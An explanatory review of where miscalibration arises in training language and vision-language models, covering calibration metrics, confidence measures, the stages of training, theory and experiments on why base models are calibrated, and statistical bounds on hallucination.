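# Where miscalibration enters the training of language and vision-language models

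## What calibration means and how these models are trained

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. When a calibrated model gives 70% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them are correct. Meteorologists judged their forecasts this way long before machine learning researchers did, and called the property validity or reliability (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*). Researchers now apply the concept to language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text.

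A user can't judge from accuracy alone whether to rely on a particular answer. Two models may both be right 90% of the time, but if one has low confidence on most of its errors, a user can find those answers and check them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3, and found no calibration figures in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include such figures. Evidence on calibration therefore comes largely from outside researchers working with open models, whose weights they can download and test at different points in training.

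Developers build these models in stages. They first train a base model on a very large body of text, and this model is often well calibrated. They then turn it into an assistant through several more rounds of training, each with its own data and objective (the quantity that training raises or lowers). Only some objectives penalize misplaced confidence.

### Measuring the gap

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual formal definition. Write Ŷ for the model's answer, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

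P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are right. It is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because any single answer is either right or wrong. A model can also be calibrated without being very accurate. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

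No test set contains enough answers at every exact confidence value, such as 0.813, to check calibration at each one, so researchers sort answers by confidence into bins, most often ten, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a reliability diagram. Perfect calibration lies along the diagonal, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

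Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N the total, acc(m) the accuracy in the bin and conf(m) its average confidence. Zero is perfect. Take a model that answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight |
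|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 | 0.4 |

ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The whole error comes from the answers with 90% confidence.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ in each answer and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

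A lower Brier score is better. The 100 answers above score 0.222, and most of that would remain even if the model were perfectly calibrated, because the score is also higher when a model fails to tell right answers from wrong ones. This makes a Brier score hard to read on its own as a measure of calibration, which is one reason ECE remains the standard measure despite its faults.

### What ECE leaves out

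ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. It is 0.15 both for a model with 90% confidence and 75% accuracy and for one with 75% confidence and 90% accuracy. Average confidence minus accuracy does show the direction. In the earlier example it is 0.78 − 0.69, or nine points of overconfidence. When some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, this difference can be near zero while ECE is large, so both measures are useful.

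A change in accuracy can change ECE even when confidence stays the same, which complicates comparisons between stages of training, since training usually changes accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence q and is right with frequency a, so its ECE is |a − q|. If q stays at 0.9, a rise in accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts ECE from 0.3 to 0.1. ECE can also rise if a training stage makes the model worse at following a benchmark's answer format and accuracy drops. Yang and colleagues propose comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweighting the answers until the accuracies match. Few of the studies that follow models through training do either, so their ECE figures need to be read alongside their accuracy figures.

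A low ECE also doesn't mean that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the example gave 69% to all 100 answers, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that even a crudely overconfident model can have a low ECE on easy tests. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time and always fully certain has an ECE of only 0.03.

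The usual measure of separation is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The example model scores about 0.58, and the constant 69% scores 0.5. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the answers. Halving every confidence would make calibration much worse but leave AUROC unchanged. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects both calibration and separation. The overconfident original answers score 0.222, which is worse than the 0.214 for the uninformative constant 69%. If the model keeps its two confidence levels but lowers the 90% to 75%, the score improves to 0.209.

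Finally, ECE depends on how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts an equal number of predictions into each of ten bins. The same answers can give different ECE values under the two schemes, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

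### Four ways of reading confidence

All these measures need a confidence for each answer, and a language model offers several candidates.

Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities that the model already computes. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, so on a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the probability of "B" serves directly as confidence in B. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks with length, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead. This does not account for paraphrase. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which are all the same answer to a question about the capital of France. If a model gives these wordings probabilities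 of 40%, 35% and 20%, it is 95% confident in the answer, even though the most likely wording has a probability of only 40%.

Sampled confidence avoids this problem. The researcher asks the same question many times, groups the responses by meaning and uses the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues group them with a second language model that reduces each response to a short answer. The result depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the samples follow the model's distribution. Near 0, the model repeats its most likely response, so sampled confidence approaches 100% for any question.

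Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to "(A)" when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. This is also a token probability, but the token is a judgement about the answer rather than part of the answer itself.

With verbalized confidence, the model writes its confidence as a number or a phrase. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied this for assistant models in *Just Ask for Calibration*. A typical prompt, from *ConfidenceBench* (2026), asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. Verbalized confidence works with any model that returns text, and it is the only one of the four that an ordinary user sees.

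A model can be calibrated on one of these and badly off on another because they are different quantities, produced by different computations, and ordinary training doesn't force them to agree. For example, a model might answer "Sydney" nine times out of ten when asked for the capital of Australia, which makes its sampled confidence 90%. Shown "Sydney" as a proposed answer, the same model might put only 30% on "true", since recognizing an error is a different task from avoiding one. Asked to state its confidence as a number, it might write 95 if high numbers were common in its training text.

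Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, point out that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it, so the same answer can score low after a bare question and high after the prompt that produced it. When a study reports that a stage of training harmed calibration, the claim holds for one kind of confidence under one style of prompt. Two studies that seem to contradict each other may therefore have measured different things.

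### Proper losses

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. A loss is proper if its average is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones. The most important example is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what occurred.

Consider an answer that is true 60% of the time, and a model that reports probability q for it. The average cross-entropy is

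L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The slope of the expected loss is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6. The loss is 0.673 there, 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.984 at q = 0.9 and 1.85 at q = 0.99, so it rises quickly as the model exaggerates its confidence. With the Brier score as the loss, the expected loss is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q², which is also lowest at q = 0.6.

Suppose instead that the objective gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. There are two candidate answers. The first is right in 60% of such cases and the second in the other 40%. If the model produces the first with probability q, the average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest at q = 1, so the best policy is always to give the first answer, with a sampled confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%.

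Training with a proper loss does not guarantee a calibrated model. The true probabilities minimise the loss on average over the whole distribution of data, but training uses a finite set of examples, sometimes several times over. Guo and colleagues describe how a network that already gets nearly all its training examples right can still lower the loss by becoming more confident about them, and those examples provide almost no evidence against the added confidence.

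The loss also acts only on the probabilities it scores. A written "Confidence: 80%" is a string of tokens, as *ConfTuner* (2025) stresses. Ordinary cross-entropy training scores how probable that string is as text, not whether the model is right 80% of the time when it writes this.

### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of the text pipeline because the institute released the data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) along with the final versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline's stages.

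*Text pretraining.* The model learns to predict each next token in web pages, scientific papers, code and other text under the cross-entropy loss, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Two shorter phases with the same objective follow. The first, midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and the second extends training to long documents. The midtraining data deliberately include some instructions and worked reasoning, so a current base model has already been trained on the kind of text that the later stages use.

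*Instruction tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains the model on prompts paired with example responses. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct used about 2.2 million of these pairs, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The loss is still cross-entropy on the next token, so the objective remains proper. But the training text has changed, and the model now learns to reproduce one chosen response to each prompt, often one written by another language model.

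*Preference tuning.* The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. Developers used about 260,000 pairs for the same Olmo model. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on the judgements to score responses, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), to make high-scoring responses more likely. DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the model to produce responses that judges prefer, and those preferences don't measure how often an answer is correct.

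In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model attempts problems, mostly in mathematics and code, and a program checks its answers to determine the reward. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), draws several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *WildTrace* (2026) reports an Olmo 3 run that draws eight responses per prompt. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the objective is the same as in the two-candidate example and has no term for confidence.

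Each stage normally starts from the previous stage's weights. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows this chain for a small OLMo 2 model, from midtraining through SFT and DPO to two successive rounds of RLVR. But developers don't always follow this order. Instruction tuning for Olmo 3 Instruct starts from a checkpoint already tuned on long reasoning traces, and the RL-Zero variants of Olmo 3 go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Comparing a base model with the released instruct model therefore measures the combined effect of everything in between.

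A VLM usually adds three components of training to a language model that already exists:

- The image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a series of vectors, gets its own training first. The data are images with captions, and the usual objective is contrastive: it raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage of this kind.
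- The connector is a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language model takes as input. In LLaVA, an early open VLM whose training Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, summarize, developers freeze both the encoder and the language model and train only the connector, so that the language model predicts the right text for each image.
- Visual instruction tuning uses questions and instructions about images together with responses. LLaVA's developers keep the encoder frozen and update the connector and the language model, with cross-entropy on the response.

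Newer systems do much more training between the connector stage and instruction tuning. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes 67 billion tokens of connector training for Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's open family of VLMs, followed by about 2.1 trillion tokens of mixed image and text data with every component trainable. Supervised tuning, distillation (training on the outputs of stronger models) and reinforcement learning come after that. Instead of adding vision to a trained language model, some developers train on images and text together from early in pretraining, which the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls native multimodal pretraining. When vision is added to a trained language model, the choice of that model matters for calibration. The LLaVA models that Chen and colleagues tested were built from Vicuna and LLaMA-2-Chat, which are chat models rather than base models, so any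 miscalibration from text tuning was already present before image training began.

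## Next-token prediction: why base models are often calibrated

Pretraining uses a proper loss, but that loss scores tokens, while users care about answers. On a multiple-choice question, scoring the token is the same as scoring the answer. An open-ended answer can be worded in many ways, and the pretraining objective doesn't group those wordings together. Sampled confidence does, so there is no obvious reason for it to match accuracy in a base model.

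Early evidence came mostly from questions with a fixed set of candidate answers, and it was mixed. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that T5, an early Google language model, answered questions accurately but was poorly calibrated over the candidates. Calibration improved when the researchers phrased each candidate in several ways and retrieved supporting text, so wording was part of the problem. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, when the prompt listed the options with letters. The format mattered a good deal, and adding five worked examples to the prompt improved calibration further. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's histogram for GPT-4 before reinforcement learning, which shows that this model was also well calibrated.

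Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are usually calibrated on open-ended questions also, and proposed an explanation that is part theorem and part conjecture.

### Why miscalibration leaves a gain in the loss

The explanation treats a language model as a classifier whose confidence is estimated by sampling its answers. The model counts as right if its most probable answer is right, where an answer's probability is the sum over all the ways of wording it.

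Suppose that on many questions the top answer has 70% of the probability but is right only 60% of the time. A simple change would lower the loss. On each of these questions, shrink the probability of every wording of the top answer until the wordings total 60%, and raise everything else in proportion. Each wording of the top answer then has 6/7 of its old probability, and every other response has 4/3 of its old probability. When the top answer is right, the loss rises by ln(7/6) = 0.154. When it is wrong, the loss falls by ln(4/3) = 0.288. The average change is

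0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023.

The wording in the training text doesn't affect this sum, because the probabilities of all wordings of an answer shrink or grow by the same factor. A loss on tokens can therefore affect confidence in meanings.

In general, an adjustment of this kind multiplies the probability of each response that gives the top answer by e^τ, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The value of τ depends only on the confidence level. In the example, e^τ is 0.643 at 70% confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove (Theorem 7) that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such adjustment lowers its average loss on them.

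The proof is short. For a small adjustment, the slope of the loss is the average of

τ × (confidence − correctness),

where correctness is 1 or 0. If the model is calibrated, the bracket averages zero at every confidence level, so the slope is zero whatever τ is. The loss is convex in the adjustment, so a zero slope means that the model is already at the minimum. If the model is overconfident at some level, a negative τ there lowers the loss, and if it is underconfident, a positive one does. The result holds for any way of grouping responses into answers, and the same researchers extend it to other proper losses.

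They also prove a version for models that are only roughly calibrated. For cross-entropy, their bound implies that a model with an ECE of 0.1 (computed without bins) can reduce its loss by at least 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 per question. For an ECE of 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.0002. A large calibration error therefore always raises the loss noticeably, but a small one may barely raise it, so the theory gives less reason to expect training to remove small errors.

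*Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes a similar argument with a cruder adjustment that rescales the probabilities of all responses above a single probability threshold. If rescaling would reduce the loss, training has not reached a local minimum. Because the argument uses only one threshold, it establishes a weaker property than low ECE.

### Which gains pretraining finds

Theorem 7 describes a model that has no such gain left, but it doesn't show that pretraining produces one. Nakkiran and colleagues assume, following earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues, that a base model has already made any adjustment that is easy for it to learn and would lower its loss. This is a conjecture, though a related result that Błasiok and colleagues proved partly supports it. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little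 to gain from those adjustments. The assumption is fairly modest, since it doesn't require pretraining to find the best possible model.

It does require a low loss on new text as well as on the training text. Language models differ in this respect from the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues found to be overconfident. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often continue training while the held-out loss gets worse. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* similarly finds that models whose test error is close to their training error tend to be well calibrated.

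So which adjustments are easy? A language model can't change the probability of a whole response directly. It has to change the probabilities of single tokens, beginning with the first. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the change at each token is simple if one quantity is available, namely the probability g that the finished response will give the top answer, once the candidate token has been added to the text so far. The new probability of the token is proportional to

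old probability × [1 + (e^τ − 1) × g].

For the question about the capital of France, suppose the model puts 70% on Paris and an adjustment should lower this to 60%. If the response opens with "Paris", g is about 1 and the factor is 0.643. If it opens with "Rome", g is about 0 and the factor is 1. An opening such as "It's" doesn't indicate the answer, so g stays at 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" is less likely than before, "Rome" is more likely, and "It's" has exactly its old probability, because the correction can still be made at the next token. The adjustment requires only a forecast of the model's own output, not any information about which answer is right.

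This second theorem shows that a small circuit on top of the model could carry out the adjustment, given g. The argument again relies on conjecture for the claim that gradient descent would find that circuit.

Nakkiran and colleagues turn the whole chain into a testable rule. A base model should be calibrated on a kind of question if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of its own answers. The rule covers only the model's confidence in its top answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers jointly would require a far larger family of adjustments, which they think is too large for a model to learn from samples.

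By this rule, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but may not be when they reason first, because the answer then depends on steps the model hasn't yet written. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on an objective that isn't a proper loss, although it doesn't rule it out. Supervised fine-tuning still uses cross-entropy, so the theory still applies, and a comparison of Mistral with two Zephyr models in the same work is consistent with this.

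### Over 650 evaluations

To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions:

- GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems in arithmetic.
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly competition-level mathematics.
- TriviaQA, which has trivia questions.
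- SimpleQA, which has factual questions that its makers picked to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

Every prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought (written reasoning followed by an answer). The researchers drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and used up to 10,000 questions per dataset. They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, a variant of ECE that smooths over neighbouring confidence values instead of sorting them into bins, and set it to behave roughly like ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

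Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 in these two styles. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. It was about the same for full sentences as for phrases, although sentences allow many more wordings of each answer. The theory predicts this, since the model needs to forecast its answer but not its phrasing.

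The good results on SimpleQA and OpenMathInstruct-2 also show that hard questions don't have to produce overconfidence. On a question a model usually gets wrong, its sampled answers can differ from one another.

Tan, Yang and colleagues provide some separate support in *BaseCal*, using a different measure. They observed that base models often remain well calibrated while their post-trained versions are severely overconfident. One of their methods feeds a post-trained model's response into the corresponding base model and measures confidence as the average probability the base model gives that response.

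Filtering out long responses could affect the results for short mathematical answers. Some models, especially Qwen's, wrote out reasoning even when the prompt called for only a number, and the researchers dropped any such response longer than about 15 characters. This keeps the test close to the setting the theory describes, but the figures cover only the short responses. All the results also depend on five examples in the prompt, and Kadavath and colleagues had already found that examples improve calibration.

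### Underconfidence after reasoning

With a chain of thought, the same base models became underconfident on mathematics. For the three Qwen3 base models above, the calibration error on OpenMathInstruct-2 rose to between 0.20 and 0.23. Mathematics as a subject can't be the cause, since these models were calibrated on the same dataset when they answered immediately.

This happens because the most common answer often gets only a modest share of the responses. Suppose 30 of 50 responses to a word problem reach the correct answer, 42, and the other 20 make different mistakes and scatter over a dozen wrong numbers. Sampled confidence is only 60%, but if most problems look like this one, the most common answer is right almost every time. On GSM8K, the most common answer was right close to 100% of the time, while confidence was well below that.

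Part of the effect comes from scoring the most common answer instead of a single response. In the example, a response drawn at random is right 60% of the time, which equals the confidence, so the confidence would not mislead a user who reads only one response. The underconfidence matters to someone who samples many responses and uses the majority answer.

If the top answer has 60% of the probability and is always right, correcting this miscalibration by moving all the probability to that answer would lower the loss by −ln 0.6 = 0.51 per question, over twenty times as much as in the Paris example. But the model would have to favour openings that lead to 42 before it has done the arithmetic. Once the reasoning is complete, the model can easily predict its answer, but any mistake is already in the text. The later conference version by Nakkiran and colleagues gives this reason in its abstract: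 models can't predict their final answers before they finish generating. The failure is hard to avoid because a chain of thought is useful precisely when the model could not have given the answer straight away.

### Testing whether a model can predict its own answers

The evidence so far shows that calibration appears and disappears roughly where the theory predicts. Nakkiran and colleagues also tried to measure the supposed cause directly. They sampled 50 responses to each GSM8K question in each of the three styles from five Qwen2.5 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They then reduced each response to its final answer and trained a LoRA adapter on the question-answer pairs. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model and trains a small set of added weights, so it is a reasonable test of what the model can learn easily.

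The adapter was trained to produce, directly from the question, the same distribution of answers as the original model. In the chain-of-thought setting, it had to match the final answers, including the wrong ones, without going through the reasoning. The training used no correct answers, so the test has the advantage of predicting calibration without any information about accuracy.

The researchers measured success by a KL divergence, which is zero if the two distributions of answers are identical:

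gap = (adapter's average log loss on the model's own answers) − (entropy of those answers).

The subtraction is needed because a model whose answers vary widely is hard to predict, even with a perfect adapter. The gap was estimated on 2,000 held-out questions.

Across the 15 combinations of model and style, those with a small gap also had a small calibration error. The combinations with large gaps and large errors were the chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model answering in full sentences. The smallest model's result is an exception to the general finding that size doesn't matter. The adapter's failure explains this exception, while a simple division into "direct answers" and "reasoning" would not.

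The correlation is still only tentative evidence, because it is based on 15 points from one model family and one dataset, and most of the contrast comes from the chain-of-thought runs. Reasoning changes many things besides predictability, including response length. A stronger test would vary how predictable the answers are while keeping the response style fixed.

### Where the theory stops

The argument strictly applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Nobody pretrains a model on trivia questions alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data are broad enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on each test set. To be calibrated on several datasets at once, a model must also be able to distinguish between their types of question, which is easy for four datasets as different as these.

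They expect the assumption to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions. Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching what people write. If most texts repeat a myth, a model that gives the myth 80% of the probability may be perfectly calibrated to the texts but badly overconfident when scored against the benchmark's answer key.

Calibration on short answers also doesn't automatically carry over to essays or long proofs. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a result by Braverman and colleagues that, in the worst case, even a model with very low cross-entropy can produce long texts whose randomness is far from that of real text.

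Several papers from 2026 seem to contradict the theory more directly, but mostly because they label post-trained models "base". They report very high ECE for these models on competition mathematics. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.461 on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. Its "base" is the starting point for reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, which is already post-trained. The pretrained checkpoint is called Qwen3-8B-Base. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise uses "Base" for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with an ECE of 0.169 on AIME 2025.

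*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) also used a different confidence measure, verbalized confidence, for Qwen3-14B before its reinforcement learning. The theory doesn't imply that a number the model writes about itself should be calibrated. The model's average stated confidence was 99% on a dataset where it was right 84% of the time, and 97% on one where it was right 24% of the time. ECE rose from 0.151 on the first dataset to 0.729 on the second, almost entirely because accuracy fell.

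Difficulty makes such errors larger but doesn't seem to cause them, since base models answering directly were calibrated on competition-level problems in OpenMathInstruct-2. Reasoning alone is also a poor explanation, because it made base models underconfident and these starting models are overconfident. Post-training and the choice of measure are therefore likelier causes. However, AIME problems are harder than most of OpenMathInstruct-2, so a clean test would be to have Qwen3-8B-Base answer AIME problems directly and compare its sampled confidence with its accuracy.

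## Pretraining data, model size and training length

All base models train on much the same objective, so the objective can't explain why some are better calibrated than others. The differences must come from the model's size, the length of its training or the text it trains on, which usually change together. The eight models in Pythia, an open suite of language models made for research, range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but all of them trained on the same text in the same order, from a large English corpus called the Pile.

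### Size

In an early experiment, Zhu and colleagues measured the token-probability confidence of the Pythia models on three tasks:

- Ordinary text: predict the next token at a random position in held-out text from the Pile.
- Facts: predict the first token of a named entity in text from Wikipedia.
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, after five worked examples.

On ordinary text, ECE was below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest and largest models. The task here is the same as the training objective, so the theory gives the most reason to expect calibration here. On facts, accuracy and calibration improved more clearly with size.

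On MMLU, all eight Pythia models were only slightly more accurate than chance, but ECE fell steadily as size increased. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their own limits. But the larger models also had lower confidence, which is enough to explain the fall. If accuracy stays near 25%, the level of chance with four options, the ECE of an overconfident model is roughly its average confidence minus 0.25. A model with an average confidence of 45% has an ECE of about 0.20, and one with 30% has an ECE of about 0.05, even if neither model's confidence is any higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Evidence of awareness would have to come from a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, such as AUROC.

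Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other model families. Calibration improved steadily with size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5 (which is instruction-tuned), but the original LLaMA models did not all fit the pattern. But size made little difference in tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, where models answered open-ended questions instead of choosing a letter. Size may therefore help mainly on tasks whose format small models handle badly.

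More recent work on next-token prediction also suggests that model size has little effect on calibration. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tested 45 checkpoints from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families. Adjusting each model's probabilities to improve calibration reduced its loss on held-out text by less than 0.34%. DataDecide includes models trained on C4 and Dolma, so the finding isn't specific to the Pile.

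A model can be somewhat miscalibrated even when the gain in loss is small. For example, if the loss is 2.5 per token, a 0.34% gain is 0.0085, and the bound from the previous section allows an ECE of up to √(0.0085/2) ≈ 0.065.

The loss falls considerably as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues explain why this can happen without much change in calibration. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the same context can continue in several ways. In a calibrated model, the rest comes entirely from information in the context that the model fails to use. They give the example of a model that always predicts each token with its overall frequency in the language, whatever the context. This model is perfectly calibrated but almost useless. A larger model can therefore use much more of the information in the context than a smaller one without being better calibrated.

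Size doesn't seem to help with long generated texts either. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy (randomness) of models' generations with the models' log loss on human text. The two should match, but earlier work had found that entropy per token rises as a generation gets longer, while the quality of the text declines. The paper found that this error built up at a similar rate in models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Entropy calibration is a different property from confidence in an answer, so this finding doesn't conflict with the good results on short questions.

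### Training length

Zhu and colleagues studied training length using checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from step 256 to the final step, 143,000. On ordinary text, ECE fell very early and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model can be calibrated long before it has learned most of what it will learn.

On MMLU, accuracy barely rose during training, while ECE kept falling until step 143,000, when it increased. Zhu and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause, but only as a hypothesis, since Pythia has no later checkpoints. ECE on held-out Pile text stayed low to the end, which is some evidence against general overfitting. The increase may also just be noise, because it appears at only one checkpoint of one model, whose MMLU accuracy is close to chance.

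Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, reports a more consistent decline in calibration. He trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for 3,000 steps on the WikiText-2 corpus with five random seeds, and divided the runs into phases by the confidence of the next-token predictions. Calibration worsened in all five runs from the first phase (up to step 1,500) to the second (up to step 2,900). Confidence rose slightly, and average ECE rose from 0.0049 to 0.0058. On AG News, a dataset outside the training distribution, ECE rose from about 0.033 to 0.040.

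The effect is reproducible but very small. An ECE of 0.0058 is still excellent, and the switch from WikiText-2 to AG News made a much larger difference than the change of phase. The final phase covers only steps 2,950 to 3,000, too few to show whether calibration would recover.

This experiment also may not represent pretraining. A GPT-2 model with random weights has an entropy of about 10.8 per token, because it spreads its probability almost evenly over some 50,000 tokens. The average entropy in Durai's first phase was 1.35, which suggests that the runs started from trained weights. If so, the study shows what happens when a trained model is trained further on a narrow corpus, which is closer to fine-tuning.

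### Why a calibrated base model makes errors

More training on the same text can't supply facts that the text doesn't contain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this to derive a minimum rate at which a calibrated base model makes false statements, even if its training text contains no errors.

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of such facts. In it, 160 facts appear five times each, making 800 statements, and another 200 facts appear once each. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, uses the share of statements whose fact appears only once to estimate how often new text from the same source will contain a fact missing from the corpus. Here that share is 200/1,000, or 20%.

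A model that matches the source must therefore give about 20% of its probability to lunches that the corpus never mentions. It has no way to distinguish the ones that happened from the ones that didn't. If there are a million plausible false lunches for every true one, almost all of that 20% goes to false statements, and about one in five of the lunches the model describes will be invented.

The general result, which holds with at least 99% probability over training sets, is

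hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. For n = 1,000 the last term is 0.22, so the guarantee is empty for a corpus as small as the one in the example. For 10 million documents it is only 0.002.

In this formula, miscalibration specifically measures how far the probability that a model generates a piece of information is from how often that information occurs in real text. A model that only repeats its corpus makes no false statements, but it assigns 100% of its probability to facts that make up only about 80% of new text. Its miscalibration is therefore at least 0.2, which cancels the 20% in the bound.

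The argument assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that there is no prompt, and that unseen statements don't differ too much in how likely they are to be true. It doesn't apply to errors in arithmetic, which has rules a model can learn, or in the titles of books and articles, which usually appear many times in a large corpus. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references don't have this statistical cause and may instead result from limited model capacity.

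*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the argument to prompts, to "I don't know" responses and to other types of error. Its main idea is that producing only true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from real text and half are drawn evenly from E plausible falsehoods. The language model serves as a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/E. Then

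generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − (truths / falsehoods) − δ,

where δ is the difference between how much probability the model and real text put above that threshold. Two kinds of classification error contribute to the bound:

- If the classifier accepts a falsehood, the model generates it with probability above 1/E. The same falsehood makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
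- If the classifier rejects truths, these have low probability in the model but may be common in real text. A calibrated model must put as much probability below the threshold as real text does. When true statements are few, they can't take up all that probability, so falsehoods receive the rest.

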